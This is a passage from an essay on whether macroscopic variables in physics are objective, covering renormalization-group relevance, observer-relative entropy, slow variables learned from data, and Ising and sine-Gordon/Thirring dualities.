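Lesne makes a similar point with fractal curves. The Koch curve, a jagged line, has no definite length, because measuring it with a ruler three times as long gives a result only three quarters as large. But its fractal dimension, which determines how the measured length changes with the ruler's length, is about 1.26 whichever ruler is used. Lesne argues that RG theory gives more objective knowledge than any single model because it studies how models change with scale.

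Further evidence comes from *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013), which examines how precisely spin configurations determine the 13 parameters of a generalized Ising model. These parameters are a magnetic field and the couplings between each spin and various nearby ones. The simulated magnet was 64 spins wide and at its critical temperature.

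Even when the observer could see every spin, two combinations of parameters, the field and the temperature deviation, were markedly easier to infer than the other eleven, which differed little from one another. These two stood out because the spins of a critical magnet respond together. In a magnet of this size, they carry over a thousand times as much information about a weak field as the same number of independent spins would. Machta and colleagues then repeatedly hid half of the remaining sites. The eleven became steadily harder to infer, while the leading two stayed almost as easy. *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017) derives the same pattern from RG theory, with the loss along each irrelevant direction set by that direction's exponent.

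This is probably the best evidence against the objection, because an observer who sees every spin has no preference for large distances and still ranks the same two parameters highest. But it applies only to large systems near a critical point, and to parameters rather than variables. The ranking of the other parameters appeared only once the observer's view was coarse.

### People who need the small-scale detail

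Machta and colleagues remark that nobody can infer the bond angle of a water molecule from a measurement of diffusion or needs the angle to describe diffusion. A chemist does need it, because the bend in the molecule leaves one side slightly positive and the other slightly negative, which is a large part of why water dissolves salt.

A message stored in individual spins is a more extreme case. Suppose someone writes 16,384 random bits into a grid of 128 by 128 spins and holds the spins in place. The magnetization carries about 8 bits of the message. Because the bits are independent, an RSMI network would have nothing to keep, as with the raw percolation grid, but every spin matters equally to someone who wants to read the message.

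The mildest reply to the objection is to accept all this and hold that variables are objective relative to a question. The chemist and the person studying diffusion ask different questions, and the system fixes the answer to each. This is correct but establishes little, because any variable is the best answer to some question. Even a single spin is the best summary for predicting itself. The reply is substantial only if many different observers end up with the same question, and it includes no reason why they should.

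### Irrelevant couplings with large effects

Some irrelevant perturbations matter even to people who care only about large scales. Lesne states the usual view that irrelevant directions only add corrections to the leading behavior near a critical point. To derive this, physicists repeat the RG step until the temperature deviation has grown to a fixed size. By then an irrelevant coupling has shrunk almost to zero, so they set it to zero. This fails if the quantity of interest diverges as the coupling vanishes, and physicists call such a coupling dangerously irrelevant.

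The textbook example is an Ising magnet in five dimensions. Just below the critical temperature, its free energy (the quantity that a magnet in equilibrium minimizes) depends on the magnetization $m$ roughly as

$$f(m) = -\tfrac12\,t\,m^2+\tfrac14\,u\,m^4,$$

where $t$ is the distance below the critical temperature and $u$ is a positive coupling. In $d$ dimensions $u$ has the exponent $4-d$, which is $-1$ here, so it halves whenever the unit of length doubles. But the minimum lies at $m=\sqrt{t/u}$, which grows without limit as $u$ goes to zero. Someone who discards $u$ and works from the scaling dimensions alone will predict that $m$ grows as $t^{3/4}$ instead of $t^{1/2}$. At $t=0.0001$ the two powers differ by a factor of ten.

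Suppose, for example, that the spins in a three-dimensional magnet can rotate in a plane and the crystal slightly favors six directions. This preference is irrelevant at the critical point, but in the ordered phase it determines which way the whole magnet points.

None of this depends on anyone's interests, so it doesn't support premise (3). But it does mean that a list of relevant couplings is an incomplete guide to large-scale behavior, even for someone interested only in that behavior.

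### Limited instruments in place of interests

In *Renormalisation as an inference problem*, Bény and Osborne (2013) derive relevance from what an observer can detect, regardless of the observer's interests. In their setup, Alice, who represents nature, has a physical system. Bob, the experimenter, sees it only through a noisy channel, a fixed rule that blurs or discards part of the information.

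Bob's working hypothesis is a probability distribution $\rho$, and he wants to know whether he could detect a small change $X$ to it. The channel turns $\rho$ into $\mathcal E(\rho)$ and $X$ into $\mathcal E(X)$. For ordinary, non-quantum probabilities, the relevance of the change is

$$\eta(X)=\frac{\sum_y \mathcal E(X)(y)^2/\mathcal E(\rho)(y)}{\sum_x X(x)^2/\rho(x)} .$$

The numerator measures how easily Bob could detect the change, and the denominator measures how easily someone with perfect instruments could. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.01, Bob needs about a hundred times as many observations to detect the change as the person with perfect instruments.

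Their simplest example has two quantum bits, and Bob can access only the first. If he hypothesizes that both are completely random, a change to the first bit alone has relevance 1, while a change he could notice only by measuring the second has relevance 0.

Bény and Osborne (2014), in *The renormalisation group via statistical inference*, work out a case with blurring. Alice's particle has a position with a bell-shaped distribution of width $\tau$, and Bob's instrument adds random errors of width $\sigma$. A shift in the mean has relevance

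$$\eta=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

a change in the variance has relevance $\eta^2$, and finer features of the shape have higher powers. If the errors are three times as wide as the distribution, these numbers are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Bob can then replace a complicated distribution with a bell curve of the same mean and variance and hardly notice the difference. For a field that fills space, blurred positions suppress short waves in the same way. A wave only twice as long as the width of the blur loses relevance by a factor of at least about 20,000, up to a constant. The usual RG flow then describes how a theory's couplings must change with its cutoff, the shortest wavelength it includes, if Bob is to see no difference.

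The second bit has zero relevance to Bob, however much he may care about it. This answers premise (2), since Bob's limits are physical facts rather than preferences. But they are facts about Bob, not Alice's system. If he could access only the second bit, the ranking would reverse, and Bény and Osborne say that the limitation need not involve scale. Bob also has to choose how many features to keep, because relevance declines gradually with no natural cutoff. *Bayesian Renormalization* (2023) ties the RG scale to the number of distinct observations that can be made of a system. In particle physics this corresponds to the highest energy that current equipment can reach, so a better collider would change the scale.

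Distance can limit what an observer learns, as a bad instrument does. Anything that interacts with a block only from afar receives only long-distance information, whatever it is interested in, because no processing can add information about the block. On the critical Ising cylinder with a buffer as long as its circumference, an alien beyond the buffer who cared only about the block's energy could learn roughly two millionths of a nat about it from each sample, compared with roughly 0.1 nats about the magnetization. If the alien wanted to know anything about the block, it would do best to start with the magnetization, as a human would.

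This reply gives different observers a common question, but the condition "only from afar" requires more than distance. Astronomers read the arrangement of electrons inside atoms from the light of stars many light-years away. The light carries this short-distance detail when it leaves the atoms, and empty space does not erase it. In the magnet, by contrast, information travels only through the spins of the buffer, which pass on little except slowly fading correlations. An X-ray beam would bypass those spins. Much of biology also works by contact, as when an enzyme binds a molecule of the right shape. The reply therefore covers observers who get their information from the system's own fluctuations, and it gives no reason for observers with microscopes to agree.

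### A rescaling step in particle physics

In *A Problem of Scale*, the philosopher Laura Ruetsche (2025) raises a different doubt, about whether the shrinking of irrelevant terms is always a physical effect. She discusses quantum field theory, the framework of particle physics, in which calculations tend to give infinite answers. Physicists can remove the infinities with a limited number of measurements only if the theory is renormalizable, and most possible theories are not. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, is renormalizable, which looks like extraordinary luck.

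RG theory offers an explanation. Suppose the true theory at very high energies contains every kind of interaction. At the much lower energies that accelerators reach (low energy corresponds to large distance), the nonrenormalizable interactions have become negligible. Ruetsche traces where this suppression comes from:

1. Physicists assign each interaction a mass dimension $n$, which says how its size depends on the unit of mass. In four-dimensional spacetime its coupling $g$ must have dimension $4-n$. An interaction among six fields, for instance, has $n=6$, so its coupling comes in units of one over mass squared.
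2. Pure numbers are easier to compare, so physicists multiply $g$ by a power of the cutoff $\Lambda$, the highest energy the theory covers:
$$\tilde g=\Lambda^{\,n-4}g .$$
3. They then lower the cutoff. Even if $g$ stays the same, lowering the cutoff by a factor of 1,000 makes $\tilde g$ a million times smaller for $n=6$.

Nearly all of the suppression comes from the power of $\Lambda$ in step 2. The physicist Joseph Polchinski showed in 1984 that corrections to this simple estimate do not overturn it. But using a fixed energy, such as the original cutoff, would also turn $g$ into a pure number, and then $\tilde g$ would not shrink. Ruetsche concludes that the sliding factor is chosen for convenience and is not required by a law of physics.

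One can also reach the same result by rescaling the low-energy theory to cover the original range of energies, then comparing the two theories. Ruetsche finds this odd because the low-energy theory was never meant to apply at high energies. But Ruetsche grants that for magnets and other condensed matter the same comparison has "huge payoffs", since it locates fixed points and leads to critical exponents and universality. The objection therefore does not challenge relevance in the Ising model. In that model, the same exponent can be found without rescaling, from a perturbation's effect on correlations at distance $r$.

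Particle physicists can give a similar answer. Whatever units they choose, an interaction's effect on a process at energy $E$ depends on the pure number $gE^{\,n-4}$. If $g$ is about one over the square of the original cutoff, a six-field interaction contributes about a millionth at a thousandth of the cutoff energy. This prediction is the same even in units where $g$ is not small. The answer still assumes that the question is about low energies, which was the original objection, though here the limits of accelerators impose that assumption.

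Ruetsche's last point is harder to answer. Some of the best-known low-energy theories are not renormalizable, so if RG theory explains why low-energy theories are renormalizable, its explanation also covers theories that aren't. One example is Fermi's theory of beta decay, the process that turns neutrons into protons. Its interaction has a coupling with $n=6$, which makes it irrelevant by the RG definition, and $gE^2$ is only about $10^{-11}$ at the energies of a decaying neutron. Yet this interaction makes free neutrons decay, in about 15 minutes on average, and no renormalizable interaction in the low-energy theory can.

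### Believing what survives changes at short distance

Scientific realists hold that successful theories get something right about parts of the world nobody observes directly. Past successful theories turned out to be partly false, so realists have to say which parts of current theories to believe. Some use RG theory to do so, a position called effective realism.

In *Scientific Realism Made Effective* (2017), Porter Williams criticizes interpreting a theory as if it were true at every length. This requires a mathematically rigorous theory, and in 2017 nobody had constructed one for any interacting quantum field in four spacetime dimensions. Philosophers who did this ended up studying theories of worlds with two or three spacetime dimensions. Williams recommends instead interpreting effective theories, which specify the distance below which they stop applying.

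Fraser (2018), in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*, says more about what to believe. Physicists can move the cutoff of a quantum field theory, or add nonrenormalizable interactions near it, with almost no effect on what the theory predicts for colliders. The success of those predictions is therefore no evidence for the details near the cutoff. But changing the correlations over much longer distances would ruin the predictions, so Fraser proposes that realists believe in those correlations. They hardly depend on what happens at high energies, so they should also survive the discovery of new physics there.

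We can calculate whether a prediction changes when the cutoff moves, so this test does not require anyone to care about large distances. But it does start from the predictions that current experiments can check. Fraser concedes a related difficulty. Because physicists often characterize correlations by their connection to scattering experiments, believing in the correlations might amount to believing that the experiments will come out as predicted, which an antirealist believes too.

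The other difficulty is that the calculation varies the short-distance physics only within a certain space of possible theories, and a future theory of quantum gravity might lie outside it. Ruetsche, in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018), argues that the traditional grounds for skepticism therefore remain, but now apply to the space of theories. Dougherty (2023), in *Effective and Selective Realisms*, finds that a conservative form of effective realism has no positive account of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, and that a more radical form still needs much development. *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* (2023) examines models in biology and elsewhere that are likewise insensitive to most of their parameters, and concludes that this insensitivity supports only a minimal realism.

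Effective realism is also persuasive in large part because we don't know what happens far above collider energies. It is therefore sensible to believe only what does not depend on the physics there. In the Ising model, by contrast, we know the microscopic variables exactly. The magnetization's long-range correlations persist under many changes to the couplings, which is a good reason to consider them a real feature of the magnet, but no reason to consider the individual spins less real.

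## Macroscopic variables defined by time: thermodynamics and slow variables

Temperature and density count as macroscopic variables in a glass of water because they persist, not because of long-range correlations. Physicists can therefore also select variables by their behavior over time, keeping those that change slowly or help to predict the future.

### What collisions leave behind

In room air, a molecule flies about 70 nanometers between collisions, nearly 200 times its own diameter. A tiny error in where two molecules meet changes the angle at which they rebound, and the next flight turns that into a much larger error in position. Suppose each collision multiplies the error a hundredfold. An observer who starts with positions accurate to $10^{-30}$ of a molecule's diameter then loses track after 15 collisions, or about two nanoseconds. (Exact laws of motion preserve the information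 in principle, but nobody with finite precision can use it.)

The three quantities in Wentworth's gas example are exceptions. When two molecules collide, one gains the energy that the other loses, so the total energy $E$ in an insulated box stays constant. Sealing the box fixes the number of molecules $N$, and rigid walls fix the volume $V$. Total momentum changes because molecules bounce off the walls. For a gas of single atoms, $E$, $N$ and $V$ determine the pressure, $2E/3V$, as well as the temperature and the spread of speeds.

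The number of macroscopic variables a system has depends on the timescale. In a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen at room temperature, the number of molecules of each gas stays fixed for years. After a spark, the gases react, and of these counts only the numbers of hydrogen and oxygen atoms stay fixed. Over days, energy leaks out of any real box, so the energy is not fixed either.

Conservation also explains the variables of fluid dynamics. Because energy is conserved, it has to flow out of a warm patch of air for the patch to cool, and it has farther to go if the patch is large. In still air, a temperature ripple with a wavelength of a millimeter fades in about a millisecond, while one with a wavelength of a meter takes about 20 minutes. Mass and the three components of momentum are restricted in the same way. These five conserved densities give a fluid's density, temperature and velocity at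 each point. Everything else about the molecules' velocities settles down within a few collisions.

Physicists can find these variables without knowing about molecules. Hu (2012), in *Emergence*, quotes the reminder that physicists derived the equations of viscous flow in the early nineteenth century, when the existence of atoms was still in doubt. Hu also warns that deleting molecular coordinates one by one never leads to temperature. Someone has to construct the collective variable, and choosing it well is a large part of the work, though conservation laws determine much of the choice.

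### Two kinds of argon

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that thermodynamics nevertheless depends on the experimenter. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2. They are identical except that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an element that nobody has discovered yet. Put half a mole of A1 in the left half of a box and half a mole of A2 in the right half, then remove the partition. An experimenter today sees argon mixing with argon and assigns no change in entropy. A later one, who has Whifnium, assigns an increase of

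$$\Delta S = nR\ln 2,$$

where $n$ is the total number of moles and $R$ is the gas constant. For one mole, this is 5.8 joules per kelvin.

The disagreement has physical consequences. If a Whifnium piston replaces the partition, A2 seeps through it but A1 does not. A1 pushes the piston as it expands into the whole box, and at room temperature it can do about 860 joules of work, using heat from the surroundings. A material that let only A1 through would allow A2 to do the same amount of work as well. For the experimenter who knows of only one argon, the gas ends in the state in which it began and heat has turned entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Jaynes concludes that the law holds for a chosen set of variables only as long as nobody manipulates a variable outside the set.

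On this view, total energy is a property of the molecules' exact state, or microstate, while entropy measures the size of the class of microstates that share the chosen macroscopic values. Two experimenters who choose different macroscopic variables can therefore assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, calls entropy "anthropomorphic" for this reason, but adds that the size of the class measures the experimenter's control over the microstate as well as ignorance of it. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, hold that a system has many entropies, depending on the resolution of the experiment.

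Other physicists object to defining entropy in terms of what anyone knows. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the Gibbs entropy, which is defined for a probability distribution, with the Boltzmann entropy, which is defined for an individual system. The two nearly agree for a large system in equilibrium. Boltzmann's definition doesn't refer to ignorance, but it still requires dividing microstates into macrostates, so Jaynes's question about who chooses the division remains.

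Jaynes's argument weakens the gas example less than it may seem to. Collisions conserve the number of A1 atoms and the number of A2 atoms whether or not anyone knows about Whifnium. The full list of conserved quantities is a fact about the gas, and experimenters choose which of them to track. Their choice is also limited, because Jaynes requires the chosen variables to have reproducible connections, such as an equation of state, and a variable that collisions scramble in nanoseconds has none.

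### Relative to an observer, but not subjective

In a 2012 book on Maxwell's demon, the philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker argue that macrostates are relative to an observer and still objective. *How macrostates come about?*, by Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó, makes this idea precise. A thermometer in a gas interacts with it, and the interaction limits which states of the two can occur together. Each mercury level corresponds to one set of gas microstates, and those sets are the gas's macrostates relative to the thermometer. A pressure gauge groups the same microstates differently, but neither grouping depends on anyone's beliefs. Hemmo and Shenker add that the sets humans can tell apart overlap with the sets that obey thermodynamic laws, which they consider a contingent fact about humans.

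Gömöri and colleagues accept most of this but point out that in an ideal gas, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature whether or not anyone measures them. They imagine a world with the same gas law but without thermal expansion or any other process that a thermometer could use. Temperature would still obey the law there, but it would not be a macrostate by Hemmo and Shenker's definition. The definition seems to describe how observers access temperature better than it explains what makes temperature macroscopic.

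Their formal examples also bear on premise (3), that agreement between procedures is evidence about the system. Agreement is evidence only if we know independently that at least one of the instruments responds to the system. If a mercury thermometer tracks the gas and an alcohol thermometer always agrees with it, both track the same property. But two displays wired to one broken sensor also agree perfectly, and neither tracks the gas.

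Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, defend objectivity with a version of the argon case. Alice can tell two gases apart and Bob cannot. Entropy limits how much work someone can extract with given equipment, so it differs for Alice and Bob, but they can agree on how much work each could extract. Robertson and Prunkl compare this to special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the reference frame, but everyone agrees on its value in any particular frame. Entropy is relative to the resources someone has, which makes it less fundamental, but it is still a matter of fact.

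They also reply to James Clerk Maxwell, who thought that the second law reflects human clumsiness with molecules. Experimenters can now manipulate single molecules, yet this has not raised the maximum efficiency of engines. (Whether a general principle guarantees that it never will is still in dispute.)

This is a good answer to the charge of subjectivity, but it makes entropy objective relative to a question, and here the equipment determines the question. It doesn't single out one set of equipment as the right one.

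### Work measured with limited precision

*Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (Rubino, Brukner and Manzano, 2025) calculates how an imprecise instrument affects dissipated work, which is the work spent beyond the change in free energy $\Delta F$, the minimum the process could require. The example is a quantum oscillator with 12 energy levels and an instrument that can only identify which block of three levels the oscillator is in. The experimenter measures the block, resets the oscillator to an even mixture of that block's levels, applies a constant force and measures again. The coarse instrument gives at least as much dissipated work as a precise one for forces up to about 6 in the model's units, but less for forces above about 7.

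The laws keep their form. At every precision, the average work is at least $\Delta F$, and

$$\frac{P(W)}{\tilde P(-W)}=e^{(W-\Delta F)/T},$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of different amounts of work $W$, and $\tilde P$ gives them for the process run backward. Experimenters with different instruments can use this relation to infer the same $\Delta F$.

Part of this agreement comes from how Rubino and colleagues assign an energy $E_J$ to a block $J$ of $N_J$ levels with energies $\epsilon_j$:

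$$N_J\,e^{-E_J/T}=\sum_{j\in J}e^{-\epsilon_j/T}.$$

If the levels are 1, 3 and 5, the block's energy is 1.96 at $T=1$ and 2.87 at $T=10$. The rule guarantees that the free energy is the same at every precision. The results also depend on the reset and on non-overlapping blocks. The relation between work and its backward counterpart generally fails without the reset, or if the instrument sometimes reports the wrong block, as many real ones do. So the laws hold under a particular kind of imprecision, but even then the amount of work, which engineers care about, depends on the instrument.

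### Learning slow variables from data

Physicists can read slow variables off the laws of motion when there are conserved quantities, but nobody can do this for a bacterial colony. In *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023) learn such variables by applying the information bottleneck to time. They compress the system's present state while preserving information about its state a time $\Delta t$ later, which replaces the distant environment used in the spatial case.

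The horizon $\Delta t$ does the job that the buffer does in space. Suppose the system has no memory beyond its present state and has settled into equilibrium. Its behavior then breaks up into modes, which are functions of the state that each fade at their own rate. If a mode has lifetime $\tau$, the correlation between its present and future values is $e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$, and it enters the summary when $\beta$, the number of stored bits that one bit about the future is worth, reaches

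$$\beta_\tau=e^{2\Delta t/\tau}.$$

The threshold for a mode to enter the summary is one over its squared correlation, as it was for blocks and environments. With a horizon of five hours, a mode that lasts ten hours enters at 2.7 and one that lasts an hour enters at about 22,000. Schmitt and colleagues proved that just above the first threshold, the summary depends only on the slowest mode. Out of equilibrium, the result is approximate and requires a steady state and a clear gap between the slowest mode and the rest.

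A conserved quantity is the limiting case, with an infinite lifetime and a threshold of 1. The method would not select it, though, if it didn't vary between samples. In data from a single sealed box, for example, the energy is always the same, so knowing it reduces no uncertainty.

The number of variables worth keeping depends on the system's noise. Schmitt and colleagues simulated a particle in a landscape with two large valleys, each divided into two smaller ones. When the noise is weak, the particle rarely leaves its small valley, and a summary with four values carries roughly two bits of information about the future. When the noise is strong, only the large valley matters, and a summary with two values carries nearly all the information available, about one bit.

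The number of variables needed also depends on what the summary is for. In a simulated wave with two independent rhythms, using more than two variables gave no further information about the future. But three were needed to represent the motion without artificial jumps, and four to describe it with simple linear equations.

### Vortices and bacteria

Water flowing past an obstacle sheds whirlpools alternately to the left and right. Schmitt and colleagues gave a neural network simulated flows described by velocities at about 100,000 points and limited it to two variables. The variables traced a near-circle at the right frequency and matched the slowest modes found by a standard linear method. Two were necessary because this rhythm consists of a pair of modes that fade at the same rate. Any mixture of the pair would do equally well, so the data determine the plane spanned by the two modes but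 not the axes within it, as with the electric fields of hot dimers.

The network found the same kind of rhythm in a YouTube video of dyed water and in satellite images of clouds streaming past Guadalupe Island. The satellite video had only 62 frames and covered less than one cycle.

The biological test used ten colonies of cyanobacteria, which have a daily clock run by three proteins. A fluorescent marker made the clock visible, and a microscope took a picture every hour. The network received pairs of pictures three hours apart, which showed whether a cell was brightening or dimming, and its prediction horizon was eight hours. Two variables captured nearly all the information that larger summaries did. In the plane of these two variables, each colony traced a loop, wide for some and narrow for others. Schmitt and colleagues went back to the pictures and found that cells brightened and dimmed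 together in the wide-loop colonies but were out of step in the narrow-loop ones.

They had done this without knowing how the colonies differed. They later learned that the colonies had received different concentrations of theophylline, a chemical that controlled production of the clock proteins, and that the wide and narrow loops corresponded to these concentrations. The network had therefore detected a difference that an experimenter had created.

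This is better evidence for premise (2), that a procedure can find the variables without prior knowledge, than another example with a magnet would be, though ten colonies is a small sample. The biologists had also chosen a marker for the clock, and the researchers had cropped the pictures to exclude the growth of the colonies. With a different marker or uncropped pictures, the most predictive variable might have been something else.

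### When slow and large come apart

For conserved quantities, selecting variables by time or by size usually gives the same result, because variations over long distances fade slowly. The same is true of a magnet at its critical temperature, where large aligned regions take far longer to reverse than small ones. Schmitt and colleagues note that the slowest modes of a fluid are typically its large-scale patterns.

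In other cases the two criteria disagree. If the molecules in a room all move slightly faster from east to west than up and down, the imbalance extends across the whole room, but collisions remove it within nanoseconds. A changed letter in a bacterium's DNA is less than a nanometer long but can last for thousands of generations.

Different questions about time can also lead to different variables. *Machine-Learning Optimized Measurements of Chaotic Dynamical Systems via the Information Bottleneck* describes a search for measurements that, when repeated, capture all the information a chaotic system creates. In a gas, such measurements would have to track the details that collisions amplify, but a search for slow variables discards those details.

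A very hot Ising magnet most clearly shows the difference between variables defined by time and variables defined by distance. Its spins are nearly independent, so an RSMI network finds no variable worth keeping. If the spins flip one at a time, a region with extra up spins loses them equally fast whatever its size. If instead neighboring spins can only trade places, the number of up spins is conserved. Extra up spins then have to spread out, and doubling the width of the region makes the excess last four times as long, so magnetization is a slow variable. For a given total magnetization, snapshots of the two magnets in equilibrium have the same statistics, so no method that uses only snapshots can be used to determine which magnet has the slow variable.

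## Dualities: one system with two sets of macroscopic variables

Physicists can describe a two-dimensional Ising magnet exactly with a second set of spins on different sites and at a different temperature. An exact translation between two descriptions with different basic variables is called a duality. Ferrari, Gupta and Iqbal (2024), in *Machine learning and optimization-based approaches to duality in statistical physics*, define a duality as a translation in which every observable quantity in one description has a counterpart in the other with the same average, and products of quantities become products of their counterparts. De Haro and Cinti (2025), in *Dualities in Physics*, require one-to-one maps between the states of the two descriptions and between their quantities. These maps must preserve the quantities' values and be consistent with the laws of motion.

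Relabeling the spins would also meet these definitions. Dualities are more interesting because a quantity that involves two neighboring sites in one description can involve a long row of sites in the other. This matters for premise (3), that different reasonable procedures find the same variables, because most of these procedures look for functions of nearby microscopic variables.

### A hot magnet with a cold description

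Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found the Ising duality in 1941. One way to derive it compares two expansions that *Conformal invariance of lattice models* (2011) describes:

1. Two neighboring spins contribute a factor $e^{Kss'}$ to the probability of a configuration. Since $ss'$ is either 1 or −1, this equals $\cosh K\,(1+ss'\tanh K)$.
2. Multiply out these factors for the whole grid. Each term picks out some of the grid's edges, and summing over the spins cancels every term in which a site has an odd number of picked edges. Only closed loops remain, with a factor of $\tanh K$ for each edge.
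3. Now put a new spin $\sigma$ at the center of every square, with coupling $K^*$, and draw a line wherever two neighboring new spins disagree. These lines run along the edges of the original grid. They also form closed loops, because they separate up regions from down regions, and each edge contributes a factor of $e^{-2K^*}$.
4. The two sums run over the same loops, so they agree up to a constant factor if $\tanh K=e^{-2K^*}$. This is the same condition as

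$$\sinh 2K\,\sinh 2K^*=1 .$$

A magnet with $K=0.3$ is hot and disordered, while its dual, with $K^*\approx0.617$, is cold and ordered. As $K$ rises, $K^*$ falls, and the two are equal at about 0.441. If the magnet has only one phase transition, it must happen there, because a transition at any other coupling would imply a second one at the dual coupling. As *Kramers-Wannier self-duality and non-invertible translation symmetry in quantum chains* (2024) recounts, Kramers and Wannier located the critical temperature this way before Lars Onsager solved the model exactly.

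### Order in one description is a string in the other

Ferrari and colleagues give the rule for translating a pair of neighboring spins:

$$s_is_j\;\longleftrightarrow\;e^{-2K^*\sigma\sigma'},$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the new spins on either side of the edge between $s_i$ and $s_j$. To translate two distant spins, multiply the pairs along a path that joins them. Every spin in between appears twice and cancels, so the left side is just the product of the two end spins. On the right, nothing cancels, and the result is a string of factors along the whole path. (Any path between the same two ends gives the same average.)

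The translation also works in reverse, so the magnetization of the new spins corresponds to a string quantity in the old ones. This quantity is defined on a path across the grid. Each pair of neighbors that the path separates contributes a factor, and the quantity is the product of these factors. In the hot magnet at $K=0.3$, the factor is 0.55 if the two spins agree and 1.82 if they disagree. Ordinary spin correlations in this magnet fall by almost half with each site, but the average of the product levels off at about 0.96 as the path gets longer. In a cold magnet, the corresponding average falls to zero. De Haro and Cinti call the dual magnetization a disorder parameter because it is nonzero in the disordered phase.

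The energy behaves differently. At the critical coupling the rule simplifies to

$$s_is_j\;\longleftrightarrow\;\sqrt2-\sigma\sigma',$$

so the energy of a single edge translates into the energy of a single edge, with its sign reversed and a constant added. Energy is a local quantity in both descriptions, while magnetization is local in only one.

The duality is also incomplete, because it covers products of an even number of spins but not the direction in which the whole magnet points. *Additivity, Haag duality, and non-invertible symmetries* (2025) describes the same limitation in a quantum version of the model, where the operator that implements the duality maps to zero every state that changes sign when all the spins are flipped.

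### What a local information criterion would select

Suppose an RSMI network receives the same magnet in both sets of variables. The duality matches averages, so there is no fixed rule for turning one configuration of old spins into one configuration of new ones. A random procedure can do it, though, on a flat grid with open edges:

1. Join each pair of agreeing neighbors with probability $1-e^{-2K}$, which is 45% at $K=0.3$. This gives a sample of the random-cluster model, as *Exact Sampling for the Ising Model at all Temperatures* (2010) explains.
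2. Consider all the ways of keeping some of the joins so that every site has an even number of them, and choose one at random. *Random even graphs* (2007) shows that this gives loops with the probabilities needed here.
3. Treat the loops as boundaries between up and down regions of new spins, and flip a coin to decide which regions are up.

The network should find nothing worth keeping at large distances in the hot magnet's own spins, but in the converted samples it should find the dual magnetization, which carries one bit about the environment. At first sight, premise (3) seems to fail badly, since the same procedure applied to the same magnet finds a variable in one case and none in the other.

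But the bit is only the result of the coin flip in step 3. Every converted block and its environment both reveal which way the coin landed. If the new spins along the outer edge always pointed up, the blocks would share almost no information over long distances, as in the original data. The conflict is more serious when the original magnet is cold, because the direction it points is then a physical fact that a compass could detect, and the translation into hot spins loses it.

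At the critical point, both descriptions are critical Ising magnets. The theorem of Gordon and colleagues implies that the network will extract the ordinary magnetization from the original spins and the dual magnetization from the dual spins. Both have scaling dimension 1/8, but they are different variables. The network could not extract the dual magnetization from the original spins, because the string that connects a block to its environment passes through the buffer, which the method leaves out. The next variable in the ranking is the energy, which the two descriptions share.

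The filters that Gökmen and colleagues found in hot and cold magnets support part of this, because the dual is also an ordinary Ising magnet. The statements about converted samples are deductions from the procedure and the theorem, not experimental results.

### Twists that are particles

A duality can also exchange elementary and composite objects. The sine-Gordon model describes a field $\phi$ on a line, whose energy is lowest when $\phi$ is a multiple of $2\pi/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the coupling. It can be pictured as a row of pendulums hanging from a rubber band. Small ripples can run along the row, and a full twist in the band can move along it as a stable lump called a soliton or kink. The massive Thirring model, which looks quite different, describes fermions (particles of the same broad type as electrons) on a line, with an interaction of strength $g$.

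In 1975 Sidney Coleman argued that these are the same theory if

$$\frac{4\pi}{\beta^2}=1+\frac{g}{\pi}.$$

*Massive and Massless Monopoles and Duality* sets out much of the dictionary:

| Sine-Gordon model | Thirring model |
|---|---|
| Kink (a full twist) | Fermion |
| Twist in the opposite direction | Antifermion |
| Ripple particle | Fermion and antifermion bound together |
| Net number of twists | Fermions minus antifermions |
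| Weak coupling (small $\beta$) | Strong attraction (large $g$) |

Coleman wrote of the sine-Gordon and Thirring models that "a single theory has two equally valid descriptions" (quoted in *Sidney Coleman's Harvard*, 2016). Benfatto (2007), in *Massless Sine-Gordon and Massive Thirring Models*, later proved their equivalence rigorously when the sine-Gordon interaction and the Thirring mass term act only in a finite volume.

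As in the magnet, the exchange involves a non-local quantity. No local function of $\phi$ creates a kink, because a kink shifts $\phi$ by a full step everywhere on one side. *LonTI Lectures on Sine-Gordon and Thirring* (2022) describes how Stanley Mandelstam used an integral of the field to build an operator that creates a kink, and showed that this operator behaves like a fermion. The fermion density, however, corresponds to the slope of $\phi$, so it is local in both descriptions.

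The two models also have the same particles with the same masses. As $\beta$ increases, kinks become lighter relative to ripple particles. At $\beta^2=4\pi$, a ripple particle is as heavy as two kinks and ceases to exist as a separate particle. In the Thirring model, $g=0$ at this point, so the attraction that bound the pair disappears. The descriptions differ only in which particles are elementary, and *Duality, Fundamentality, and Emergence* (2018) concludes that the soliton and the elementary particle have equal status.

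In holography, the two descriptions differ even in their number of dimensions. The best-known example, the AdS/CFT correspondence, relates a theory of gravity to a quantum field theory without gravity that has fewer dimensions. Position along the extra dimension corresponds roughly to the RG scale in the field theory. Physicists have much evidence for this duality but no general proof.

### Training networks to find dualities

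Ferrari and colleagues treated the search for a duality as an optimization problem. They simulated an Ising magnet and a second one with an adjustable coupling. A small network translated each pair of neighboring spins in the first magnet into a function of seven nearby pairs in the second. Training adjusted the coupling and the translation to make the averages of various products agree between the two magnets.

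With 15 runs at each coupling on 8 by 8 grids, the network found three kinds of solution. Some runs recovered the original magnet, some found an antiferromagnet that differs from it only by a flip of every other spin, and others found the Kramers-Wannier dual. In the runs that found the dual, the network used a neighboring pair in place of the original one, which amounts to finding the grid where the dual spins sit. The researchers helped by choosing how the network treated horizontal and vertical pairs, and with other choices it found no duality.

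Several sets of spins matched the data perfectly, so matching the data could not single out one as the right one. This bears directly on premise (3).

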